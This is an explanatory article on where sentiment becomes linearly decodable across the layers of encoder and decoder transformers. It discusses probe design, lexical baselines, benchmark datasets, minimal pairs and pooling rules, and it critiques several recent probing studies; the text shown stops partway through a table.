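# Where sentiment becomes linearly decodable across the layers of encoder and decoder transformers

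## What it means to read sentiment from a layer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them in a series of steps called layers. Sentiment, or polarity, is the positive or negative attitude a text expresses towards its subject. Ordinary language-model training uses no sentiment labels, yet a very simple classifier can often recover a text's sentiment from the vectors. How well this works depends on which layer the vectors come from, so researchers fit a separate classifier at each layer and plot the scores against depth to see where they rise and peak.

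### One review, layer by layer

A model might receive the review "A good film? Hardly." It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This review might become six tokens, four words and two punctuation marks. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, in a table. BERT and GPT-2 also add a vector for the token's position. At this point, the vector for "good" does not depend on which words surround it.

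Each layer then makes two additions to every vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X^{l-1}$ stands for all the vectors that position $i$ may draw on. The first addition is attention, which carries material from one position to another. It compares a learned projection of the vector at $i$ with learned projections of the vectors at the permitted positions and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights. Several such units, the attention heads, run side by side. The feed-forward step (FFN) works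 on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. So only attention can bring "Hardly" to bear on "good", and the feed-forward step recombines whatever has already arrived.

Neither step replaces the vector. After any layer it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, a running sum that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. What a layer writes there persists until another layer cancels it, and they report hints that some components do exactly that. Sentiment could therefore be easy to read at one depth and harder to read further up. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step. Modern models rescale the input to each step, whereas BERT rescales the sum itself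 after each addition, so its vectors are not quite a plain sum.)

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Our six tokens in a 12-layer model give 6 × 13 = 78 hidden states, counting the embeddings as layer 0. Each has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A sentiment label belongs to the whole review, so a researcher needs a rule that turns each layer's six vectors into one. This step is called pooling, and the choice of rule affects the results a good deal.

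### Two architectures and two training objectives

In an encoder-only model such as BERT, every token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state depends only on those tokens (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). In our review, an encoder's hidden state at "good" can therefore come to reflect the later "Hardly", which takes the praise back. In a decoder, the hidden state at "good" is, at every layer, exactly what it would be in "A good film? Absolutely." Only the decoder's hidden states at "Hardly" and the full stop can reflect both the praise and its reversal.

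What the model learns to predict is a separate matter. Encoders such as BERT learn by masked language modelling: the training procedure hides some tokens, and the model has to restore them from the text on both sides. Decoders learn by causal language modelling, which means predicting each next token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single predictions, as Ferrando and colleagues set out. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

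$$\log P(\text{text}) = \sum_{k} \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

where $t_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $t_{<k}$ stands for everything before it. Training raises this sum for real text.

The differences in attention and training objective usually occur together. If a position could attend to the next token, the model could predict that token by copying it, so causal training has to block attention to later tokens. Restoring a hidden word works better with context from both sides. Other pairings are possible, but the models people usually probe follow this pattern, and they tend to differ in training data as well. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, relays the warning that such comparisons support conclusions about particular trained models, not about architectures in general. If sentiment peaks at different depths in BERT and GPT-2, that alone does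 not show whether attention, objective or data is responsible.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and checks the total against a threshold:

$$\text{predict positive if}\quad w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b > 0, \quad\text{otherwise negative.}$$

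The researcher fits the weights on labelled texts while keeping the model frozen, then tests the probe on new texts. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the weighted sum measures how far along that direction a text lies. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without changing it.

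Researchers use a linear probe mainly because a more powerful one could compute sentiment itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the vectors preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. If we used a second transformer as the probe and fed it the embeddings from layer 0, it might classify reviews very well, but we would learn nothing about the first transformer from its score.

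The effect also appears with much smaller probes. On part-of-speech tagging from ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a network with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. When they gave every word an arbitrary tag, which a probe can only memorise, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Using a linear probe reduces the danger, but it can still memorise enough to need controls.

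Linear decodability also matters for a transformer in particular, because, according to Elhage and colleagues, each component takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection. If a property lies along a direction, the next layer could therefore pick it up in one step, though it may not do so.

### Present, decodable, used

"Layer 8 contains sentiment" is ambiguous. On the weakest reading, it means that somebody with unlimited computing power could work out the label from the layer's vectors. This is almost always true, so it is not very interesting. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under certain conditions, different prompts give a decoder-only model different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes that GPT-2 meets those conditions. The last layer's hidden states, taken together,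 therefore identify the text, and with it everything the text reveals about sentiment. The same must be true of earlier layers, because the model computes the last layer from them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, similarly conclude that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. They assume that no two contexts produce the same vector, which ignores the limited precision of real computers. They also argue against preferring simple probes. A probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors, so anyone who wants to measure that information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

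I think this argument is right about the question it addresses, but it leaves no use for a layer profile, because a perfect probe with access to all of a layer's vectors would do equally well at layer 0 and layer 12. Layers can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the label, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by recommending that the field study ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that captures this. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. The usable information that $X$ gives about a label $Y$ is

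$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with $X$ in hand, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, it is the quantity that a linear probe gets at, and it is what "linearly decodable" refers to.

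Under the data processing inequality, information about a label cannot increase as a network processes its input, but usable information can. An encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in full, but a reader cannot use them until the message is decrypted, which adds no information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a raw printout of the image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would alert a person to the lion.

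A toy calculation shows how a layer could do this for sentiment. Let $g$ be +1 if a review contains a word of praise and −1 if it contains a word of blame. Let $n$ be −1 if something in the review reverses that judgement, and +1 if nothing does. The sentiment is then the product $gn$: "not bad" comes out positive, and "A good film? Hardly" comes out negative. No weighted sum of $g$ and $n$ separates the positive cases from the negative ones, since each pair sits at opposite corners of a square. But a feed-forward step with two units can compute $\max(0,\, g+n)$ and $\max(0,\, -g-n)$ and write their total into a spare coordinate. That total is 2 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one. A linear probe fails before this step and succeeds after it, although $g$ and $n$ were there all along. (Real models may well do something messier.)

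In our review, $g$ comes from "good" and $n$ from "Hardly", so attention first has to bring them to the same position. One token's hidden state can therefore gain information with depth. The inequality applies to all of a layer's hidden states together, and attention moves information among them. A probe on a single token's vector may improve from one layer to the next because more of the review has reached that token, because the layer has made the information already there easier for the probe to read, or both.

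A probe cannot establish that the model uses sentiment, in the sense that its output would change if the sentiment signal in its hidden states did. Belinkov stresses that the researcher trains the probe after the model and separately from it, so a good score shows only a correlation between hidden states and labels. He describes experiments in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was of no use for the model's task. To show that the model uses sentiment, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

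### Where layerwise probing came from

Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The idea of training one linear probe per layer goes back to Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, their probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

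Sentiment need not follow the same curve. The image network is trained to make its categories linearly separable at the final layer, but a language model is not trained to do this for sentiment, so sentiment could be most decodable at any layer. A rise in decodability with depth also need not come from learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

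*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known early study of BERT's layers. Tenney and colleagues looked for eight linguistic properties in the 24-layer model and found that they appeared in a rough order from the early layers to the late ones: parts of speech, sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The properties appeared at about the same relative depths in the 12-layer model, which is one reason to compare models by relative depth rather than layer number.

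People sometimes rely too heavily on this older result. Sentiment was not among the eight properties tested. The probes also used weighted mixtures of layers, so the results don't give a separate score for each layer. The semantic properties were much less localised than the grammatical ones, and many examples could be solved in the lowest layers using what Tenney and colleagues call heuristic shortcuts. Sentiment is an obvious candidate for such shortcuts because individual words often reveal it.

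### Sentiment is not the same label as "a sentiment task"

Some recent work seems to address this subject but decodes the kind of task a prompt sets rather than the polarity of a text. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, gave three GPT-2 variants synthetic prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions, and trained probes to tell the three kinds apart. In this design, a positive review and a negative one would have the same label.

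The numbers are also shaky. At the final layer, the probes averaged 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for the larger gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium, the largest of the three. Accuracy fell from distilgpt2 to gpt2, yet the paper describes a consistent improvement with scale. In a separate layer-by-layer run, gpt2-medium approached 90% in its final layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% average.

Bouwens is more careful in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper. It covers 16 task categories in four instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests), using 128 layer probes but only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others, but the exact order depended heavily on how Bouwens scaled the vectors before fitting the probes. The order under the default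 scaling had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from raw vectors, and 0.101 with the order from vectors set to unit length. Bouwens therefore reports only early, middle and late phases.

Any layer ranking, including one for sentiment, could be sensitive to scaling in the same way. The specific depths do not carry over to sentiment, because a probe can recognise a sentiment-analysis prompt from a stock phrase such as "Review:" without any information about whether the reviewer liked the film.

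## Choosing texts that word counting cannot solve

Suppose a researcher probes a model on film reviews in which the words "wonderful" and "dull" are enough to predict most of the labels. Those two words already have different embeddings at layer 0, so the probe does well before any layer has run, and its accuracy barely changes across layers. Accuracy might peak at layer 7, but a lead of one or two points over the other layers is weak evidence that the model computes a review's sentiment there.

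In one common set-up, the layer-0 probe is itself a word counter. Suppose the researcher averages a text's token vectors (mean pooling) and the model adds no position vectors. For a text of $T$ tokens, the probe's score at layer 0 is then

$$w\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} e(t_i) + b \;=\; \sum_{v}\frac{c_v}{T}\,(w\cdot e_v) + b$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times vocabulary item $v$ occurs and $e_v$ is its embedding. Every word gets one fixed weight, $w\cdot e_v$, whatever surrounds it. That makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier, which sees the words in a text but not their order. It has one advantage over an ordinary bag-of-words classifier. The embeddings come from pretraining, so a probe that learns from "superb" may also get "excellent" right without having met it in a labelled text.

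### Four sentences with "good" and "bad"

A word-only linear classifier scores a sentence by adding a constant and one weight per word. Let $c$ be the sum of the constant and the weights of the words that all four sentences below share, and let $g$, $d$, $r$ and $n$ be the weights of "good", "bad", "really" and "not".

| Sentence | Label | Score | With $c=0$, $g=1$, $d=-1$, $r=0$, $n=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
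| The film was really good. | positive | $c+g+r$ | 1 (right) |
| The film was not good. | negative | $c+g+n$ | −1 (right) |
| The film was really bad. | negative | $c+d+r$ | −1 (right) |
| The film was not bad. | positive | $c+d+n$ | −3 (wrong) |

The scores of the two positive sentences add up to $2c+g+d+r+n$, and so do the scores of the two negative ones, so no choice of weights can put both positive scores above zero and both negative scores below it. The classifier can reach 75% accuracy, as in the last column, but never 100%.

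Even the 75% makes word counting look better than it is. Many probing papers report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. Here the AUC is 0.5 for any weights, because whenever a positive sentence scores higher than a negative one, the remaining negative sentence scores higher than the remaining positive one by the same amount. A linear classifier trained to minimise log loss gives every sentence a probability of one half. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the words contain no usable information about the label for a linear classifier.

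A mean-pooled probe at layer 0 has the same limits, because the sentences are equally long and "really" and "not" occupy the same position. A probe at a later layer does not have these limits, as the earlier calculation with praise and its reversal showed. If a probe's accuracy on sentences like these climbs from chance to near 100%, the layers in between have computed something that can't be obtained by counting words.

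A usable test set needs more than four sentences, or a probe with hundreds of coordinates will memorise them. It should cover many adjectives and reserve some of them for testing only. Separating the negation from the adjective, as in "I would not call the film bad", also helps, because a classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words can learn "not bad" as a unit.

### The usual datasets

Most sentiment probing uses collections that people built for training and ranking classifiers, not for separating words from context.

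| Dataset | Texts | Size | Labels | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews, about 19 words, plus phrases cut from them | 67,349 training items, 872 validation, 1,821 test | positive, negative | crowdworkers rated each phrase; the neutral ones are left out |
| IMDb | whole film reviews, typically a few hundred words | 25,000 training, 25,000 test | positive, negative | the reviewer's own star rating, without the middle of the scale |
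| Rotten Tomatoes | one-sentence review snippets, about 20 words | 10,662, half of each label | positive, negative | the site's "fresh" or "rotten" mark for the review |
| Emotion | short tweets | 16,000 training, 2,000 validation, 2,000 test | sadness, joy, love, anger, fear, surprise | hashtags that the writers added |
| TweetEval (sentiment task) | tweets | about 60,000 | negative, neutral, positive | human annotators |

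Some of these details matter for a layer profile. Most SST-2 training items are fragments, some only a word or two long, so a probe trained on them learns the polarity of words directly. SST-2 takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, so training on one dataset and testing on the other can leak test sentences. IMDb leaves out lukewarm reviews, where single words presumably help least. The Emotion dataset is labeled with emotion categories, not polarity, and many of its tweets name the feeling outright after "i feel". The sentiment task in TweetEval, a collection of seven tweet-classification tasks, has a neutral class, so its scores are not comparable with two-class scores.

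Word counting goes a long way on the film reviews. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and bigrams*, compared naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, with support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the widest gap between the classes. notebook.community's *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis* lists these accuracies for their models:

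| Classifier | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, single words | 83.55% | 77.94% |
| SVM, single words | 86.95% | 76.23% |
| Naive Bayes, with word pairs | 86.59% | 79.03% |
| SVM, with word pairs | 89.16% | 77.72% |
| SVM on naive Bayes ratios, with word pairs | 91.22% | 79.38% |

Without word pairs, the SVM on naive Bayes ratios reaches 88.29% on IMDb, the best result there for a single-word classifier. That leaves about 12 points for context to add, or 9 once word pairs are included. Rotten Tomatoes leaves over 20, probably because a single sentence gives the classifier fewer words to average over. Rotten Tomatoes is therefore the better of the two for testing whether decoding accuracy rises with depth. SST-2 shares its source, so a similar baseline is a fair guess for its full sentences.

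### Setting the baseline and reporting the gain

The lexical baseline should use the same training and test texts as the probe. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which multiply a word's count in a text by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the word. The researcher tunes its regularisation (the penalty on large weights) on the training texts, as for the probe. A weak baseline makes any probe look good, so it is worth trying more than one baseline. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning found that naive Bayes did better on short snippets and SVMs on long documents, and that adding word pairs consistently improved sentiment classification. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of review classification, found no such gain over single words. The project page for *Baselines and Bigrams* mentions at least two other 2012 papers whose results on the same data were no better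 than those of a linear classifier with word pairs.

The accuracies of the single-word baseline, the word-pair baseline and the layer-0 probe should then appear beside the profile. The gain at layer $\ell$ is $A_\ell - A_{\text{lex}}$, the probe's accuracy minus the lexical baseline's. Subtracting this constant does not change which layer is the peak, but it shows how much of the probe's accuracy the words alone could account for.

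Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, report nearly all of this, though for emotion categories and not for polarity. They took 400 descriptions of personal situations for each of ten emotions and probed all 29 levels of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer decoder. A held-out fifth of the texts gave these accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
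| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 54.6% |
| Best probe (layer 11) | 63.6% |

The best probe, at layer 11, scores 53.6 points above chance. Word counting alone scores 44.6 points above chance, or 83% of that gain. The remaining 9 points are well outside sampling error, which is about 1.7 points for a test set of 800 texts. The embedding probe and the TF-IDF classifier score almost the same, as expected from the formula for mean-pooled embeddings, so pretrained word knowledge seems to have added little here.

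Bollepally and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of emotions. For furious against grateful, probably the closest these labels come to negative against positive, classifiers using word counts reached 87.5% and those using hidden states reached 98.0%. For afraid against terrified, the figures were 61.4% and 60.3%. Both methods did well on the first pair and poorly on the second, so a dataset containing only pairs this easy or this hard would be of little use for studying layers.

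### Pain against pleasure in Gemma-2

A baseline can also mislead. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned decoder, a game in which it picks a number from 1 to 3 to collect points. Some prompts attach a feeling of pain to one option and others attach pleasure, at a stated intensity. Probes on the last token's vector separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 at layers 0 and 1. (The paper numbers the first transformer layer 0, so this is after one round of attention, not at the embeddings.)

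The prompts follow a template, with "pain" in one kind where the other has "pleasure". For the two kinds to be distinguishable at the last token, attention only has to copy some information about that word forward, which one layer can do. The model does not have to compute whether anything is good or bad.

The paper's lexical baseline, a classifier on counts of words and word pairs, had an AUC of 0.259. Bianco and Shiller reverse its predictions to get 0.741, and conclude that the baseline keeps substantial signal but falls well short of the probes. I don't think the comparison supports that conclusion. A count of the word "pain" alone separates the prompts as printed, so a working baseline should reach 1.00, and a result far below 0.5 suggests a fault in the fitting or scoring. The probes also had an advantage, because the researchers scored them on the same prompts they had fitted them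 to. The listed intensities yield only about 36 distinct prompts, while each hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. With that many coordinates per example, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Bianco and Shiller caution that the early separation is compatible with strong lexical cues.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts with opposite labels that differ as little as possible. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, built 210 such pairs for sentiment across ten domains. The texts in each pair differ by only one adjective, as in "excellent food" and "terrible food". This removes differences in topic, length and grammar, so a probe cannot succeed by labelling texts about hotels negative and texts about books positive.

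It does not remove the word cue, though, because the adjective is now the only thing that reveals the label. A TF-IDF classifier on single words scored 0.80, which is the word-only baseline for this dataset. It probably scored below 1 because some adjectives in the test pairs never occur in the training pairs. Probes on OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer decoder with public training checkpoints, averaged 0.976 accuracy across all layers after 36,000 training steps. The gain of almost 18 points over the baseline may come mostly from pretrained knowledge of adjectives. An average that high also leaves little room for accuracy to rise with depth, so these pairs can show that polarity is decodable but are poorly suited to finding the layer where it becomes so.

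If one half of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the words they share push the classifier towards the wrong answer, and the floor comes out too low. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes keeping both halves on the same side of the split.

The same paper has a harder design for moral judgement that would also work for sentiment. Its 200 pairs keep the main action constant and change its motive, target, consequence or circumstances. For example, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" is paired with the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The word-only floor drops to 0.63. A stronger test trains the probe on three of the four constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. On the fully trained model, the probe averaged 0.848 in this test, compared with 0.598 for a bag-of-words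 classifier. Early in training, the layer where these pairs were most decodable settled at layers 8 to 10 of 16.

Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the model derives moral value from context. The result does rule out memorised word identities. But "safe" and "hurt", or "innocent" and "guilty", also differ in pleasantness without any context, and a probe could use that difference in the pretrained word vectors to transfer between constructions. A layer-0 probe on the same transfer test, which the paper does not report, would show how much of the 0.848 depends on context. For sentiment, using every adjective both with and without negation removes this confound, because each word then appears equally often under both labels.

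### Fragility, when accuracy has hit the ceiling

When every layer scores about 97%, accuracy can't distinguish them. Reblitz-Richardson proposes also measuring fragility, the smallest level $\sigma$ of random noise added to the hidden states at which the trained probe's accuracy falls below 0.6.

For a linear probe, only the noise along the probe's direction matters. If a text lies a distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary, noise of size $\sigma$ leaves it there with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all texts had the same margin $m$, accuracy would fall to 0.6 at $\sigma \approx 4m$. Critical noise thus measures how far apart the classes are, and this distance can keep changing after the probe classifies nearly every text correctly.

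Critical noise also grows with the overall size of the vectors, since doubling every hidden state doubles every margin. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early layers on the paper's simpler, single-word moral pairs. After each layer's activations were rescaled to the same size, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that this remaining gap is a real difference in robustness. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units but was roughly flat after rescaling.

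The measure did better when comparing models at matched layers. Three versions of the model, fine-tuned on different texts, had almost equal peak accuracy (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750). The version trained on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" was the most fragile both before and after rescaling, though the interval for one of the two differences only just excluded zero. All these fragility results come from moral pairs. For sentiment, rescaled fragility is a reasonable addition to a saturated profile, but it can't be expected to turn easy texts into hard ones.

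### Sarcasm and texts without emotion words

In a sarcastic text, the words suggest the opposite of the writer's attitude. "Wonderful, another three-hour sequel" is a complaint, and recognising it takes some knowledge of what people think about long sequels. Sarcasm should be hard for a word counter, but its labels are less reliable because annotators disagree about what a stranger meant. Ready-made collections also tend to label something other than polarity. For example, TweetEval's irony task labels whether a tweet is ironic, not whether its attitude is positive. A researcher who wants sarcastic texts for a polarity probe has to add polarity labels and include sincere texts with the same words.

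Texts can also leave out emotional vocabulary altogether. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through the situation. In one scene about grief, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn across from it. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three topic areas, and 96 neutral texts on the same topics serve as controls. Keeman compared the scenes with 80 texts that do use words such as "devastated" and "furious", in six decoder models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

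Probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999 in every model, and performance reached its ceiling between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers. Probes also distinguished the eight emotions almost perfectly when the texts contained emotion words (AUC of at least 0.999), but without those words the AUC fell to between 0.933 and 0.989, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Vivid writing does not seem to explain the separation of emotional from neutral scenes, because a probe on one of the 1-billion-parameter models classified none of 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions as emotional.

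Keeman's evidence that models detect emotional significance without relying on keywords is weaker than it looks. Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of emotion and sentiment words, and most scenes contained none. But a trained classifier could learn to associate words outside those lists, such as "urn" or "hospital", with emotional scenes. Keeman reports no trained bag-of-words baseline, so it is unclear how much of the early success could be matched by word counting. Keeman also wrote all the scenes alone, and no panel of readers confirmed the labels.

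Distinguishing emotional from neutral text is also different from distinguishing positive from negative, since grief and ecstasy are both emotional. The most useful part of the design for studying polarity is the transfer between the two sets of texts. When Keeman trained the eight-emotion probes on texts with emotion words and tested them on scenes without, the AUC was between 0.809 and 0.943, and in the opposite direction it was between 0.924 and 0.961. A sentiment study could run the same test at every layer by training probes on reviews full of words like "wonderful" and "dull", then testing them on reviews that only describe events, such as people walking out before the end.

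## Turning a text into one vector per layer

Let $h_1,\dots,h_T$ be the hidden states of a text's $T$ tokens after some layer. The four common pooling rules are

$$v_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}h_i,\qquad v_{\text{last}}=h_T,\qquad v_{\text{CLS}}=h_{\text{CLS}},\qquad v_{\text{max}}[j]=\max_{i}\,h_i[j]$$

where $[j]$ picks out the $j$-th coordinate. The CLS token is the special token that BERT-type encoders place at the start of every text. Max pooling treats each coordinate separately, so its result can combine values from many tokens and need not resemble any one of them. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, a mean dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while a maximum brings it out but is more sensitive to outliers.

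### "Good it was not"

Suppose each word of the text "Good it was not" is one token. The table shows which words the hidden state at each position can reflect.

| Position | In a decoder | In an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | all four words |
| it | Good it | all four words |
| was | Good it was | all four words |
| not | Good it was not | all four words |

However many layers a decoder has, only the state at "not" can hold the corrected sentiment, and last-token pooling takes precisely that state.

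Mean pooling mixes it with the other three. A linear probe's score for a mean is the mean of its scores for the single tokens:

$$w\cdot v_{\text{mean}}+b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\,(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

If the first three positions each score +1, because the decoder has processed only praise by then, the state at "not" must score below −3 to make the average negative. An encoder can make all four scores negative. In "Bad it was not", where the first three positions might each score −1, the decoder's state at "not" must score above +3 to make the average positive. A decoder could produce such extreme states, but next-token prediction doesn't particularly encourage them. The problem grows with length. If a 100-token review reverses its verdict in the last ten tokens, the decoder's first ninety scores don't change.

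Max pooling has a different limitation in a decoder. Adding words at the end of a text leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged, so each coordinate of the maximum can rise but never fall. An added "not" changes the pooled vector only if its hidden state exceeds the previous maximum in at least one coordinate.

More selective rules can lose the reversal altogether. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling rules for decoders, includes a mean over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Taggers that use the standard universal categories usually label "not" as a particle, so this mean leaves it out. In our example the rule keeps only "Good", and in a decoder the state for that word contains no trace of the negation.

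English usually puts negation before the word it negates. In "It was not good", a decoder's hidden state at "good" can therefore reflect "not". A test set of such sentences will make mean pooling look safer in decoders than it is, because the hidden state at a word cannot reflect a reversal that comes later. To expose this limit, a researcher needs sentences with late reversals, such as "A good film? Hardly."

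CLS pooling makes sense only in an encoder. A special token at the start of a decoder's input can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every text and a probe on it can do no better than guessing. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on two non-sentiment datasets. Last-token and mean pooling reached F1 scores between 0.851 and 0.866, while a trainable CLS token at the start scored 0.301 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other. The paper attributes the failure to a limited training budget, but if attention was causal throughout, more training would not have helped.

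### What each rule predicts for the layer profile

A mean-pooled profile should start near the lexical baseline, because the layer-0 probe can use only word counts, and any later rise is a gain over that baseline.

With last-token pooling, the layer-0 vector is the embedding of the final token, often a full stop. The layer-0 CLS vector is the same for every text. Probe accuracy therefore starts near chance for both, and it can rise only after attention has moved evidence from other tokens to the pooled position. One layer can be enough, as it was for Bianco and Shiller's pain and pleasure prompts. The number of layers needed for a review's sentiment has to be measured.

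The same model could thus have its onset layer at 0 under mean pooling and at 5 under last-token pooling. The later onset would show when sentiment information reaches the last position, although that information might be decodable from layer 0 at the positions of the words that carry it.

Using different pooling rules for encoders and decoders complicates comparisons between architectures. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), for instance, uses CLS pooling for BERT-style encoders and last-token pooling for decoders, with mean pooling as a further option. If an encoder's CLS profile peaks later than a decoder's last-token profile, the cause could be the token position or the architecture. Mean pooling applies the same rule to both, but the resulting vectors still aren't equivalent, because most of the hidden states in a decoder's mean reflect only part of the text.

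Pretraining does not require the CLS vector or the last token's hidden state to summarise sentiment. BERT's original training used the CLS vector to predict whether one passage followed another. A decoder uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token, and the token that follows a full stop may depend little on whether the review was favourable.

### How much the rule matters in practice

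For sentiment in decoders, mean pooling and using the last token can give similar results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two in three language models. The AUC was 0.006 to 0.015 higher with mean pooling in all three, but no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Max pooling did worse than using the last token in every case. This version scored every token with a direction fitted at the last token and kept the highest score, whereas the coordinate-wise maximum defined above combines the token vectors before scoring. The order doesn't matter for a mean, because averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the average vector. The paper attributes the worse results to the fitted direction not transferring to other positions, and leaves open how a direction fitted on all tokens would perform.

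The best pooling method varies by label. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

Text length also matters. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token embeddings degrade sharply as the input grows, because a single position has to represent the whole text, and that mean pooling is more robust. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the state at an end-of-text token depends heavily on the tokens just before it. Both papers are about general-purpose text embeddings, so the size of the effect may differ for a sentiment probe, but a 300-word IMDb review may still produce a different profile from a 19-word SST-2 sentence. The bias towards recent tokens could even help a last-token probe when a review ends with its verdict.

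*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) lists several remedies from work on embeddings. SGPT, a method for turning decoders into embedding models, keeps the mean but gives later positions more weight:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+T}\,h_i$$

In "Good it was not", the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the state at "not" makes up 40% of the average rather than 25%. LLM2Vec instead lets the decoder's tokens attend in both directions and trains the model further. This may produce better embeddings, but a profile of the altered model would not describe the original decoder.

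### Choosing a place inside the layer

"The vector after layer 8" usually means the residual stream once the layer has made both its additions. A researcher can also read the intermediate results. In a modern layer, which normalises the input to each step, a vector $x$ passes through eight places:

| Place | Formula | Content |
|---|---|---|
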